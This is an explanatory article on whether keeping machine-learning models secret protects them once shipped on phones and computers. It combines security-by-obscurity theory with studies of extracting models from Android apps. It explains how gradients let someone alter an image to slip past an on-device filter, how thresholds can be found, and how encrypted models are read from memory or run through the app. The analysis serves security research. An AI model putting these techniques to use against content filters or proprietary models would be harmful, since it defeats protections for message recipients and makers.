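# Secrecy as protection for machine-learning models shipped on user devices

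## What is shipped when a model runs on a device

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to examples. A server-side model runs on its operator's computers, and people send it queries over a network. An on-device model is a file on the user's own phone or computer, which runs it. On-device models transcribe dictation, sort photos, detect scam pages in a browser and blur nude pictures in messaging apps. Although every copy sits on hardware the makers don't own, they often keep the contents secret, some to protect an investment and some because they fear people would use the knowledge to get around a filter.

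In *High-performance ML & GenAI deployment on edge platforms*, Google claims that LiteRT, its software for running models on phones and other devices, has billions of users across more than 100,000 applications. The models have also grown. In June 2026 Apple announced two language models for its devices: AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion learned numbers, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. The device keeps the larger model in flash storage and copies parts of it into working memory as a request needs them. Apple runs three other models on servers.

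Google's counterpart is Gemini Nano. *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？* (ケータイ Watch, 2026), an article on a Japanese mobile-phone site, reports that high-end Pixel, Galaxy, Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp phones include it. The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, needs recent hardware, and Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, found only seven phones on Google's list for it.

### The parts of a model

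*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025), a study of the Android service that detects nude images, describes a model as an architecture plus learned parameters. The architecture is an arrangement of layers. Each layer is a mathematical operation, typically the multiplication of a list of numbers by a table of numbers, with some settings that the developers fix before training. The learned parameters, usually called weights, are the entries in those tables. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples with known answers. Running the trained model on new data, which is called inference, does not change them.

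Preprocessing and a decision rule accompany the model, which is of little use without them. Preprocessing turns a raw photo into numbers of the right size and range, and the decision rule turns the model's output into an action. In a simple example from Google's LiteRT documentation, the model takes a 224-by-224-pixel picture with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, and returns 1,000 scores, one for each kind of thing it can recognise. The sample program picks the highest score.

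A filter usually needs only one or two scores and a threshold. For example, a filter for someone who is afraid of dogs might hide pictures of dogs and show pictures of cats. The model's last layer produces a number z, which the standard function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to a score between 0 and 1. A photo of a terrier might give z = 1.4 and so p ≈ 0.80. The app hides the photo if the threshold is 0.5 but shows it if the threshold is 0.9, even though the weights are the same. A lower threshold catches more dogs but also hides more cats. The threshold may be stored in the app's ordinary code, outside the model file.

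### Why makers ship models, and what they give up

Google's documentation for LiteRT lists delay, privacy and connectivity among the problems that on-device models address, because there is no round trip to a server, no personal data leaves the device, and the feature works without a network. Cost is another motive. In Apple's developer talk *Meet Core AI* (2026), an engineer promised that everything would run locally "with no server and no cost per token" (cloud providers commonly bill by the token, a fragment of text). Privacy is probably the main motive for a filter on private messages, since a server would have to receive the pictures to check them. Guyomard and colleagues give privacy as the reason Google chose to detect nude images on the phone.

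The model has to fit on the device. Apple (2025) compressed most of the roughly 3 billion weights in the previous generation of its on-device model to 2 bits each. The model then takes up about 750 megabytes, compared with 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

When a model runs on a server, the operator holds the model file, the intermediate results and the hardware, while the user's phone sends a request and displays the answer. The operator can log queries, limit their number, refuse a customer or replace the model. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on mobile on-device AI and defences against them, point out that shipping a model moves it outside the boundary that its developer controls. Anybody with a phone can then study the file on their own device for as long as they like. Huang and colleagues therefore consider attacks on the model file more practical,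 in many cases, than attacks that require control over another person's inputs.

A maker keeps some control over a model after shipping it. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome, which also carries Gemini Nano, checks for a new version of the model whenever the browser starts. Chrome downloads each new version in full before switching to it, and deletes the model if disk space runs low or an employer's policy disables the feature. A maker that can update models this way can replace a weak one on most machines, but it can't take back a copy that someone has saved elsewhere.

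A copy of the file also does not give its holder power over other people's phones. Huang and colleagues stress that a person who has read every weight must still get a doctored input in front of someone else's model, and users ordinarily control what their own apps take in. This argument is good for a camera app but weaker for a filter on incoming messages, where the sender picks the picture.

### One photo, four layers

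Huang and colleagues divide an on-device system into four layers, using the example of an app that checks skin photos for signs of cancer.

Code in the input interface layer takes the photo from the camera, resizes it and rescales its colour values. A 12-megapixel photo holds about 36 million colour values, and a model with the same input size as Google's sample would receive less than half a percent as many. Someone who has the right weights but resizes or rescales pictures differently will get different scores from the real app's.

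The next layer is the model artifact, the file that records the model's structure, its weights, the shape of the input and the meaning of the output, and often extras such as a list of labels. The runtime execution layer is the software that reads this file, reserves memory and sends each operation to the main processor, the graphics chip or a specialised accelerator for neural networks.

The fourth layer is hardware isolation. The model normally runs in memory that the operating system can read, but it can instead run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the hardware seals off from the operating system. Some designs place the whole model inside a TEE, and others place only selected layers or weights there. Finally, the app turns the output into a message, in this example a melanoma prediction with a referral to a dermatologist.

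A model that runs on a device exists as a file in storage, as data in memory, and as computation in progress on a chip. Protecting the stored file does not protect the copy in memory, and Huang and colleagues conclude that protection has to cover all three forms.

### Why a model file is easier to reuse than a program

Ordinary software usually reaches the user as compiled code, which consists of instructions for a particular kind of processor. Most of the programmer's names and comments are gone, so a reader has to work out the program's purpose from the instructions. Guyomard and colleagues explain that a model file, by contrast, normally contains an explicit description of the operations and their weights. A separate program, called the inference engine or runtime, carries out the operations. Each engine supports a limited set of standard layers, so very different models are built from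 the same parts. Most engines are open source. There are only a few of them, because tuning every operation for every chip is expensive and hardly any company wants to do it again from scratch.

Models therefore ship in a few familiar formats. Huang and colleagues name three typical ones: .tflite for LiteRT, .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML and .pte for ExecuTorch, a PyTorch runtime. Apple added .aimodel in June 2026 with Core AI, the official successor to Core ML according to InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026).

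Such formats are promoted for their portability. One LiteRT file can serve Android phones, iPhones, web browsers and desktop computers. Apple's engineer calls the file that ships with an app a "source representation", which any Apple device can run. He also opens one of his own, a model that plays the game Snake, in Apple's programming environment, which displays the model's size, its mix of operations and the exact form of its inputs and outputs. These ordinary conveniences for developers are just as useful to somebody who has copied an unprotected file from an app.

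The contrast with compiled code has limits. Core AI can do part of the compilation before the app ships, and each device then produces further code specific to its hardware and operating system version, so the code that finally runs is less portable than the source file. Developers can also encrypt the file or write their own engine, and Huang and colleagues cite such measures when they call model theft "far from trivial".

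### Access, gradients and forced errors

How much a person can do with a model depends on how much of it they can read. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by their knowledge of the system. An attacker with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs, but knows little or nothing else. NIST defines white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Gray-box access covers the range between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

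Under a strict reading of this definition, someone who has copied a complete model off a phone is a gray-box attacker, because the training data never left the maker. Guyomard and colleagues use "white-box" more loosely, for anyone with access to a model's parameters. Their usage fits on-device models better, since the architecture and weights are enough to compute gradients.

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change has the largest effect. In training, the algorithm measures the model's error on a labelled picture of a cat or a dog, computes how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. With the weights fixed, one can use the same calculation to find how a small change in each pixel would affect the error, and then adjust the pixels to increase it.

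Small changes are enough because the picture has so many pixels. Suppose z in the dog filter were a weighted sum of the 150,528 input numbers, with weights of average size 0.001. If every input number, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifts by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the sum, a person would hardly notice. But the shifts add up to 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5, so the terrier's z falls from 1.4 to about −0.1. Its score drops from 0.80 to 0.47, below the threshold of 0.5, and the filter lets the picture through. Real networks are not weighted sums, but over a short distance they often behave roughly like one, with the gradient giving the local weights.

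NIST calls an attack of this type evasion, whether it causes a false negative or a false positive. The distinction matters for filters. Evasion in the narrower sense is a forced false negative, in which someone alters a picture of a dog so that the filter misses it. This defeats the filter's purpose. In a forced false positive, someone alters a picture of a cat so that the filter hides it, which makes the filter act against harmless content and the people who send it.

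Either error is still possible with only black-box access, because a person can try many variations and keep those that move the score. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind, since they need only the interface that every user has. On a person's own phone, no operator counts the attempts either. Still, gradients replace much of this trial and error with calculation. According to NIST, studying white-box attacks also helps defenders, because these attacks test a system against the worst case.

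### What a maker can keep secret

"The model is secret" can mean several things. NIST lists training data, weights and architecture as separate pieces of proprietary information. Huang and colleagues add input and output specifications and the intermediate results of a run. A working filter has other parts that its maker may want to hide, some of which don't have to be on the device.

| Possible secret | What it is | Does it have to be on the device? |
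|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | Yes, in a form that the device can compute with |
| Architecture | The layers and their arrangement | Yes, together with the weights |
| Thresholds | The scores at which the app blurs, blocks or reports | Yes, if the device makes the decision |
| Rule lists | Words or patterns that a filter blocks without running the model | Yes, if the device applies the rules |
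| Hash lists | Short codes computed from known images, for comparison with the user's pictures | Only if the device does the matching |
| Training data | The examples behind the weights | No |
| Presence | The fact that the device holds a model at all | The file is there, whether or not the maker announces it |

Makers combine these in different ways. Apple's June 2026 announcement outlines the architecture of AFM 3 Core Advanced but gives only broad categories for its training data, such as licensed or synthetic data. Google publishes the weights of some models and withholds those of related ones. Anyone can run the two smallest Gemma 4 models on their own hardware, and according to Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026), the closed Gemini Nano 4 is based on them. Outsiders can therefore inspect models related to the secret one, though it is unclear how closely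 related they are.

The model in the last row of the table caused a small scandal in the spring of 2026, when a researcher, Hanff, complained that Chrome had placed a file of more than 4 gigabytes on people's computers without asking them. Engadget, in *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, confirmed that the file, which held the weights of Gemini Nano, was there. Google replied in a statement to Android Authority (2026) that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024 and that the model powers scam detection without sending data to the cloud. Google's developer pages had described the automatic downloads the previous October, but many people who had the file on their computers had never heard of it.

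## Secret designs and secret keys: what security by obscurity means

Security by obscurity is protection that fails once an attacker learns how the system works. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, gives the example of a child-proof lock, which usually has no key and keeps toddlers out of a cupboard only because they haven't worked out the mechanism. By contrast, a burglar who knows how a front-door lock works still needs the right key.

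Security researchers mostly use "security by obscurity" as a criticism. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, note that the phrase sometimes refers only to systems whose main protection is secrecy, and they concede that hiding a design can help. If an engineer installs every good defence available without disclosing them, attackers must first discover what they are. So keeping a filter's internals private is not a mistake in itself. The test is what protection would remain if somebody published everything about the filter.

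### The enemy knows the system

The rule against relying on secret designs dates from the telegraph era. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". The third is that the correspondents can remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. The two requirements belong together because an army can't guarantee that the enemy will never capture its cipher equipment, but it can quickly change the key if that happens.

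The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering (working out a design from the finished product) as ways an enemy can obtain a cipher system. Attackers don't need the first three for an on-device model, because the company ships the product to them.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the rule more bluntly in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949): "The enemy knows the system being used." Shannon distinguished ciphers from concealment systems, such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of a message. A maker that doesn't disclose that a filter exists is using concealment in this sense, and the concealment fails as soon as one person finds the file.

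Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and called it open design. According to *Follow Good Principles*, a programming guide that paraphrases them, a protection mechanism must not depend on the attacker's ignorance. It should be public, and only a few items should need to stay secret.

### Four tests of a key

The rule exists because a key is small, random, different for each user and easy to replace, while a design is none of these. Keys are commonly 128 bits, or 16 bytes, which is small enough to store in a specially protected place. Because a key is random, an attacker can't deduce it from anything else and has to guess. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, so finding the right one at a trillion guesses per second would take about 5 billion billion years on average. If one user loses a key, other users' keys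 are still safe, and that user can generate a new one in a moment.

A design is large, and other engineers can guess the reasons for its features. Every copy of the product uses the same design, and replacing it may take years.

The secret parts of a filter do badly on these tests:

| Secret | Small? | Random? | Different for each user? | Cheap to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
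| Weights | No, up to billions of numbers | No, learned from examples | Normally not | No, the maker must retrain and retest |
| Threshold | Yes, one number | No, chosen to balance two kinds of error | Normally not | Yes, but only within a narrow range |
| Rule list | Fairly | No, it follows from the filter's purpose | Normally not | The file is, but most of its contents have to stay |
| Hash list | Each entry is, the list may not be | No, computed from particular images | Normally not | New entries are, a new hash function is not |

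Apple's compressed language model, at 750 megabytes, is about 47 million times the size of a 128-bit key. The maker can't replace its weights with new random numbers, as it could with a key, because nearly every random set would give a useless model. Another company that trains on similar data might also end up with a model that makes similar decisions without seeing the original, which doesn't happen with keys. After a leak, the maker has to train a new model, test it and send it to every device. If the new model makes many of the same mistakes, the leaked copy is still useful to attackers.

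A threshold is small and easy to change, but also easy to find. For example, someone who has the weights of the filter that hides pictures of dogs can compute the scores of their own pictures and see which ones the app hides. Each well-chosen picture halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so ten pictures narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original size. The maker also can't move the threshold far, because at 0.99 the filter would miss most dogs.

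Rule lists are even more predictable. A filter for swear words has to contain the swear words, so an outsider can guess most of the list and test those guesses. The maker can quickly issue a new list, but it must contain nearly all the same words.

The entries in a hash list look most like keys because they have no visible meaning, but anyone with the hash function and the right image can compute one. The maker can easily add entries, but to change the hash function it must recompute the whole list from the original images.

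Weights therefore behave much more like a design than a key. A maker can encrypt the model file, but the device needs the encryption key to run the model. Pavlovic describes the same problem with DVDs. Film companies encrypted the discs to prevent copying, but each disc had to carry the key to be playable. The key's location was part of the design, and anyone who learned that location could break the protection.

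### Making a model more like a key

A maker could try to give its model some of the properties of a key. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, discussed the underlying idea in a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. He imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but later ones walk around it and may tell everyone else where it is. If the owner keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones in unpredictable places, however, knowing where the old pits were no longer helps, and every attack is again like a first attack.

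One way to change which altered pictures fool the model is to fine-tune a separate copy for each phone, training each a little further so that the weights differ. This does nothing against people who want to get around the filter on their own phones, because they can read their own copies. It could do more against a stranger who sends pictures to other people without having the recipients' copies. But all the copies descend from one model and must agree about ordinary pictures, so an altered picture that fools one copy may well fool many others. The maker would also have to test and update millions of models.

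Another way is for each phone to pick its own threshold for dogs at random, say between 0.4 and 0.6. The altered terrier, with a score of 0.47, then gets through on 65% of phones. To get through on all of them, it needs a score below 0.4. In the simplified filter, this takes a shift of about 0.012 in every input number, compared with 0.0093 to get below 0.5, and nobody would notice the difference. Random thresholds also mean that honest users see the same harmless picture on one phone and not on another.

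If the filter draws a new threshold for every picture, the owner can no longer find a fixed value, but anyone can resend a rejected picture until it gets through. Unlike Swire's trespasser, who falls on a stake, a person whose picture is hidden can often try again.

A secret second model on a server is more promising, since its weights never reach the phone. In Swire's comparison, a trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, but can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. A server that silently rechecks pictures is like the camera, provided that the sender never learns the result. Apple planned such a check, a second hash on its servers, for its photo-matching system. If the app shows the server's result, the sender can still make black-box attempts, although the operator can at least count them.

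Even so, the second model is not a key, because its secrecy depends on where it is kept and replacing it after a leak would take as much work as replacing the first. The phone must also send pictures, or something computed from them, to the server, which gives up some of the privacy that checking on the device was meant to protect.

### When attackers can try again

Swire later developed these ideas into a general model in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. The article starts from a conflict between two slogans. Computer experts say that there is no security through obscurity, but a Second World War poster warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire responds by asking how much each disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

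In Swire's classification, the open-source paradigm covers disclosures that mainly help defenders, and the military paradigm covers those that mainly help attackers. The information-sharing paradigm covers disclosures that help both sides a lot, and the public-domain paradigm covers those that help neither side much.

On this account, secrecy works best when a defence is unique and attackers get few attempts. Mass-market software meets neither condition, because an attacker can buy a copy, easily probe it as often as necessary and tell others what worked. Swire puts firewalls and encryption algorithms in the same group, and a model copied to millions of phones belongs there too.

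Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire's disclosure model uses rankings of high and low rather than numbers. One of its variables, L, is the amount an attacker learns from each attack. In a comment on the blog, Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate, and named surveillance as the one clear area where everything depends on secrecy. The upper limit of L is easy to state for an on-device machine-learning model, because one successful extraction gives the attacker the entire model.

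Publication can still do harm. Swire thinks secrecy helps more often than open-source advocates admit, because they assume that disclosure gives attackers little, improves the design of defences and spreads good defences to others. All three assumptions are doubtful for a filter. The weights give attackers gradients, and although outsiders may find a weakness, usually only the maker can retrain the model and deliver the new version.

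Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when they are numerous, hard to reach privately and under nobody's command. Phone users are numerous, but a maker that updates their models automatically has something like a chain of command. Publishing the weights of these models would certainly help attackers, but it would help defenders only if the maker acted on what outsiders found. The maker may therefore have good reason not to publish a secret, even one that is very hard to keep.

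Swire's draft treated computer security and physical security as fundamentally alike. Dave Aitel, a security specialist, objected on a mailing list that people notice a stolen chair but may not notice a break-in on their computer. His objection applies well to model extraction, because the original file stays in place and the maker may never learn that someone has copied it.

### If secrecy slows both sides

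In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argues that, under certain assumptions, open and closed systems are equally secure. Opening a system makes its flaws easier to find, but it helps attackers and defenders equally.

The argument uses a theory of how software improves with testing. A program has many bugs, and bug i shows up in random tests at rate E_i, so the probability that it remains undetected after t tests is e^(−E_i t). Testers soon find the bugs with high rates, and the rest take longer and longer to find. After much testing and repair, the probability that the next test causes a security failure is approximately K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing therefore halves the risk.

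Suppose the maker hides the source code, so that each bug takes λ times as long to find. If the defenders did all their testing with the code and only the attackers must work without it, the attackers' chance per test falls to K/(λt). But if the defenders also worked without it, their t tests achieved only as much as t/λ tests would have done in the open. More bugs remain, by a factor of λ, and each is λ times harder to hit:

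(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

The λ cancels. With λ = 5, for example, 10,000 hours of hampered testing remove only the bugs that 2,000 hours of open testing would remove, but attackers need five times as long to find one of the remaining bugs.

The maker of a secret filter always has the weights, which suggests the more favourable result, K/(λt). Anderson replies that, for ordinary software, a few dozen employees test with the source code and then perhaps tens of thousands of outsiders test without it, so the outsiders soon do most of the testing. A filter may not get such help, because users who see that it has missed a picture don't necessarily report it. If the maker does most of the useful testing, secrecy keeps more of its benefit than in Anderson's example.

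Extraction reverses this, because an attacker with the weights works at full speed while honest outsiders may still have to work without them. Anderson observes that laws against reporting defects can close a system as effectively as technical barriers. If hampered outsiders have done most of the testing and the attacker is unhampered, the formula gives a risk of λK/t, which at λ = 5 is five times the risk of a fully open system.

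Anderson lists the assumptions in a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent and identically distributed, people must find them at random, and somebody must fix each one immediately. A model has more than enough errors, but the other assumptions fit it badly. Gradient calculations are not a random search, and the same calculation produces errors on one picture after another. No single line of code lets an altered picture of a terrier through, so a programmer can't fix the error by correcting one. The maker can add the picture to the training data and retrain the model, but other altered pictures of terriers may still get through.

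Anderson also gives a reason to expect trouble when a system has very many rare errors. A system with a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours on average, fails about once in a thousand hours. An attacker needs to find only one bug, but a defender who searches for a million hours has about one chance in a thousand of finding the attacker's bug first. Filters are probably similar, because there are so many ways to alter a picture slightly.

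### Who goes looking for flaws

Anderson's equations take the number of testers as given, but secrecy may affect who looks for flaws. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model this as a game in which hackers choose what to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad ones exploit or sell them. Hackers incur a cost to examine a closed system but not an open one. Whoever finds a flaw first wins, and a hacker's chance of winning is their skill weight divided by the total weight of everyone examining the same system.

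Bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to do the extra work of examining a closed system, while good hackers mostly examine open ones. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to be first examined successfully by a bad hacker. The number of hackers need not be enormous. If five people examine a system on average, the probability that nobody does is below 0.7%.

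The proof requires that bad hackers tend to gain more than good ones, that closed systems can be broken into, and that there are many potential hackers. On-device models easily meet the last two conditions. The first is plausible when people evade a filter to commit profitable crimes, but less so when they do it out of curiosity.

Park and Park also count a flaw as harmless once a good hacker has reported it, and leave out what happens afterwards. This is optimistic for machine-learning models, which are hard to repair one error at a time. Their result also requires that at least some good hackers can examine an open system without any effort or expense. It doesn't automatically hold if everyone needs a little of either, though Park and Park think it would in practice. Testing a neural network properly takes time and computing power even when its weights are public.

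### Attacks that are hard to think of

Pavlovic uses game theory to argue against Kerckhoffs's principle. Game theorists distinguish a player's secrets, such as a hand of cards, from the player's type, such as an appetite for risk. Players in a game of imperfect information know each other's types but not each other's secrets, while in a game of incomplete information the types are hidden too. For Kerckhoffs and Shannon, security is a game of imperfect information, in which the key is the secret and the algorithm is the type. Pavlovic believes that it is a game of incomplete information, and that defenders can improve their odds by hiding their own methods and studying their attackers'.

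Pavlovic also asks why cryptographers assume that attackers have limited computing power but unlimited ingenuity. An attack might take a second to run and still be extremely hard to invent. He calls this difficulty logical complexity. It is roughly the running time of the shortest program that can turn a description of the system into the attack. If that time is very long for every possible attack, the system is secure in practice even though fast attacks exist.

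His example is a bank account that a thief can rob only with a method that also yields a proof of P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture in computer science. Most computer scientists think the conjecture is true, so a proof probably exists. A proof would win a million-dollar prize, and a thief who took a million dollars from the account would leave behind a proof worth more than that.

Neural networks are a poor candidate for this kind of protection. Anyone who has the weights can attack the model using a short, general gradient calculation. Withholding the weights makes attacks harder, but Pavlovic assumes that attackers can read the system's code, because reverse engineering is usually easy and obfuscation is hard. An obfuscated program is harder to protect than encrypted data because it must still run while staying unreadable.

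Pavlovic's advice to study the attacker only works if the defender can see the attacks, and the maker of an on-device model normally can't. He also describes his security game as a toy model and leaves much of the theory of logical complexity to future work.

### Secrecy as delay

The most modest argument for secrecy is that it forms one layer among several and delays attackers without stopping them. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a related idea, the work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to defeat a defence. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, they thought this idea from physical security applied only imperfectly to computers. For models, a large part of the difficulty is that one attacker's work can be copied. If drilling into a safe takes ten hours, the next burglar needs another ten hours to drill into the same kind of safe, but somebody who spends ten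 weeks extracting a model can then send the file to a thousand people in an afternoon.

Delaying extraction is still useful if the maker uses the time to replace the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the maker ships a thoroughly different model every three months. If extraction takes one month, attackers have a current copy two-thirds of the time. If it takes four months, they never have one. The maker has to replace the model faster than people can extract it, and knowledge of the old model must be of little help against the new one. Automatic updates can deliver new models quickly, but the second condition is harder to meet because a new version for the same task will often resemble the old one. Other layers of protection must also still hold after the secret is out.

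The DVD industry ran this kind of race for years. Pavlovic writes that whenever obscurity stopped working, the industry added features to stall the copying software or sued the people distributing it. Neither response could fix the encryption, which was so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key within 18 seconds by trying all the possibilities.

Delays of this kind can end abruptly. Banks protected cash machine PINs with special processors whose design few people outside the payment industry had examined. In late 2000 researchers published the first attacks, and many more soon followed. Anderson, who cites the processors as a case of correlated bugs, judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. Criminals may have found attacks and kept them to themselves in the years before researchers published any.

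## How models are taken off devices, and how often it works

If secrecy mainly delays attackers, its value depends on how long extraction takes and how often it succeeds. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews the published attacks and tries several of them on models from real Android apps. It describes four ways an attacker can extract a model: read the model file in the app package, read the phone's memory while the model runs, infer the model from side effects such as timing or power use, or train a copy on the model's answers.

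### The four routes

The simplest way to take a model is to extract it from the app package, the compressed file that a store delivers to the phone. Anyone can download a package and unpack it on a computer. If it contains a model in a familiar format, the attacker gets the architecture and exact weights without running the app. A program can search thousands of apps this way, but it misses models that apps download after installation. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of apps from American and Chinese stores, found 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no model, and inferred that they fetch their models later.

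An attacker can also copy a model's exact weights from memory, even if the stored file is encrypted. The attacker installs the app on their own phone, runs the feature that needs the model, and searches the working memory for it. This takes more skill and patience, because the attacker has to recognise where the model begins and ends in memory, which usually requires knowing the format that the app's runtime uses. Nayan and colleagues call such attacks semi-automatic and doubt that anyone could carry them out on a large scale.

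A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as the time it takes, the power the chip draws or the radio waves it gives off. A layer with a million weights takes longer and uses more power than a layer with a thousand, so recording these traces reveals the rough structure of the network. In one attack that Huang and colleagues describe, researchers recorded the power use of open-source models and trained another model to recognise architectures from the recordings. They could then work out the architecture of an unknown model from its power use alone.

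Side-channel attackers need measuring equipment or a program running on the same device, and they often get only part of the model. Of the 14 side-channel attacks that Nayan and colleagues list, five target only the architecture. Most of the others also target the weights, and one recovers the whole model from the traffic between a computer's main processor and its graphics card. An architecture without weights can't classify anything, but it gives someone training a copy the right structure to start from.

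An attacker using the query route only needs to be able to use the model. With the filter that hides pictures of dogs, for example, they could run 10,000 pictures through the app, note which ones it hides, and train a new model to make the same decisions. This surrogate model agrees with the original on most pictures but has different weights. Nayan and colleagues point out that 10,000 queries noticeably increase a device's power consumption, so a defender might detect and stop the attack. This safeguard is weak when the attacker owns the phone, unless the app itself limits the number of queries.

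| Route | What the attacker needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| App package | A copy of the app, with a readable model file inside | Architecture and exact weights |
| Memory | Control of a phone, a way to make the model run, knowledge of its format | Architecture and exact weights |
| Side channels | Measuring equipment or a program on the same device | Architecture, sometimes weights |
| Queries | Many inputs and the model's outputs | A surrogate model |

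An attacker who fails with one method can try another. Nayan and colleagues illustrate this with a health app that diagnoses skin cancer and diabetes. If the maker encrypts the model file, the attacker turns to the phone's memory. If the maker then moves the model into a TEE, the attacker records the traffic between the TEE and the rest of the phone. If the maker scrambles that traffic, the attacker trains a copy on the model's answers to queries.

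### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encryption stops people from taking a usable model from the app package, because the file is unreadable without the key. But, as with DVDs, the device has to decrypt the contents to use them, so the app puts a readable copy of the model in memory, where the phone's owner can look for it. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted numbers, but Nayan and colleagues consider them far too slow for real apps.

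More layers of encryption don't change this, because the app has to remove them all before it can run the model. Sun and colleagues found readable models in the memory of a lending app whose maker had encrypted each model, packed the models into one file and encrypted that file too. For 12 of the 15 extracted models that they list individually, the readable copy was still intact when the app had finished using it and was about to release the memory.

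The maker of a malware detector instead left the model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model takes as input, so that a thief wouldn't know what to give it. The researchers got the list by waiting for the app to decrypt it.

Encryption sometimes fails even against someone who only searches the app package. According to Nayan and colleagues, earlier researchers had found decryption keys in the same packages as the encrypted models.

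### How many models are readable in the package

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores. Their program searched each package for traces of machine-learning software and for files that looked like models. They tested it on 219 apps known to use machine learning and 219 known not to. It missed 30 of the apps that used machine learning and wrongly flagged none of the others.

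The program decided whether a model was protected by measuring the file's entropy, the unpredictability of its bytes on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted data scores close to 8, while most ordinary model files score between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99. They counted only encryption as protection, because an attacker can often run an obfuscated model without understanding it.

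The program found models in 1,468 apps, and 602 of the apps (41%) did not encrypt them. In the American store, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores. The share of unprotected models is higher than the share of unprotected apps, since one app may contain several models. The paper reports 77%, but its own counts (4,254 of 6,522) give 65%.

Nayan and colleagues later ran the same program on about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, of which only about 3,000 were distinct, because many apps use the same model. The program could read 48.81% of all models and 33.83% of the distinct ones. The rate had gone up over the four years, although researchers had published warnings and defences by then.

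*DeMistify*, by Ren, Zuo and colleagues, gives a third count, from popular apps on Google Play. Of 15,435 models in 1,511 apps, 61% were in plain, standard formats, 37% were in formats that common software couldn't read, and 2% were encrypted. Only 5.6% of the apps used encryption, compared with the 26% that Sun and colleagues had found in the same store. Both teams used the same entropy threshold for encryption, so the difference probably comes from the choice of apps.

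The exact share varies between these counts, but in all of them a large part of the models had no encryption. Some developers use free, published models and have nothing to hide, so the counts don't show that the makers tried to keep those models secret and failed. The counts are also weak evidence about a filter whose maker has worked to protect it.

### How often encrypted models came out of memory

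Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that they extracted the models from 66% of the apps that use protection, which is the most quoted figure for protected models. In the full paper, this figure has a much smaller basis than the abstract suggests.

The researchers tried 82 of the 866 apps with encrypted models. They chose 23 Google Play apps at random and picked 59 from the Chinese stores to cover popular models and different kinds of app. In 53 of the 82, they never got the model to run. Some apps wouldn't install or work with the researchers' tools, and others required a local phone number or bank account. The model ran in the remaining 29 apps, and the researchers extracted it from 18. That is 62%, not 66%, of the apps in which the model ran, and 22% of all the apps they tried.

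Neither percentage measures how likely a protected model is to withstand an attack. The researchers deliberately used simple methods and allowed two hours per app, so a more patient attacker would probably have done better. But they also prioritised apps whose models seemed easy to reach, which favoured the attacker more than a random sample would have.

The 18 successes also affected many other apps, because app developers often buy face or document recognition from a specialist company and ship the same model as its other customers. Sun and colleagues counted 347 apps with the same models and the same protection as the 18. One model, which checks that the camera is pointed at a live person and not a photo, was in 81 apps. An attacker who wants that model can choose whichever of the 81 apps is easiest to extract it from, even if the other developers protect it better.

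### Using a model without extracting it

An attacker who only wants a model's outputs may not need its weights. Ren and colleagues built DeMistify, a tool that leaves the model in the app and makes the app run it. The tool analyses the app's code to find the few functions that load the model and pass it an image, works out the order in which to call them, and calls them with images the attacker chooses. The app decrypts the model file, passes its own licence check and runs the model as usual.

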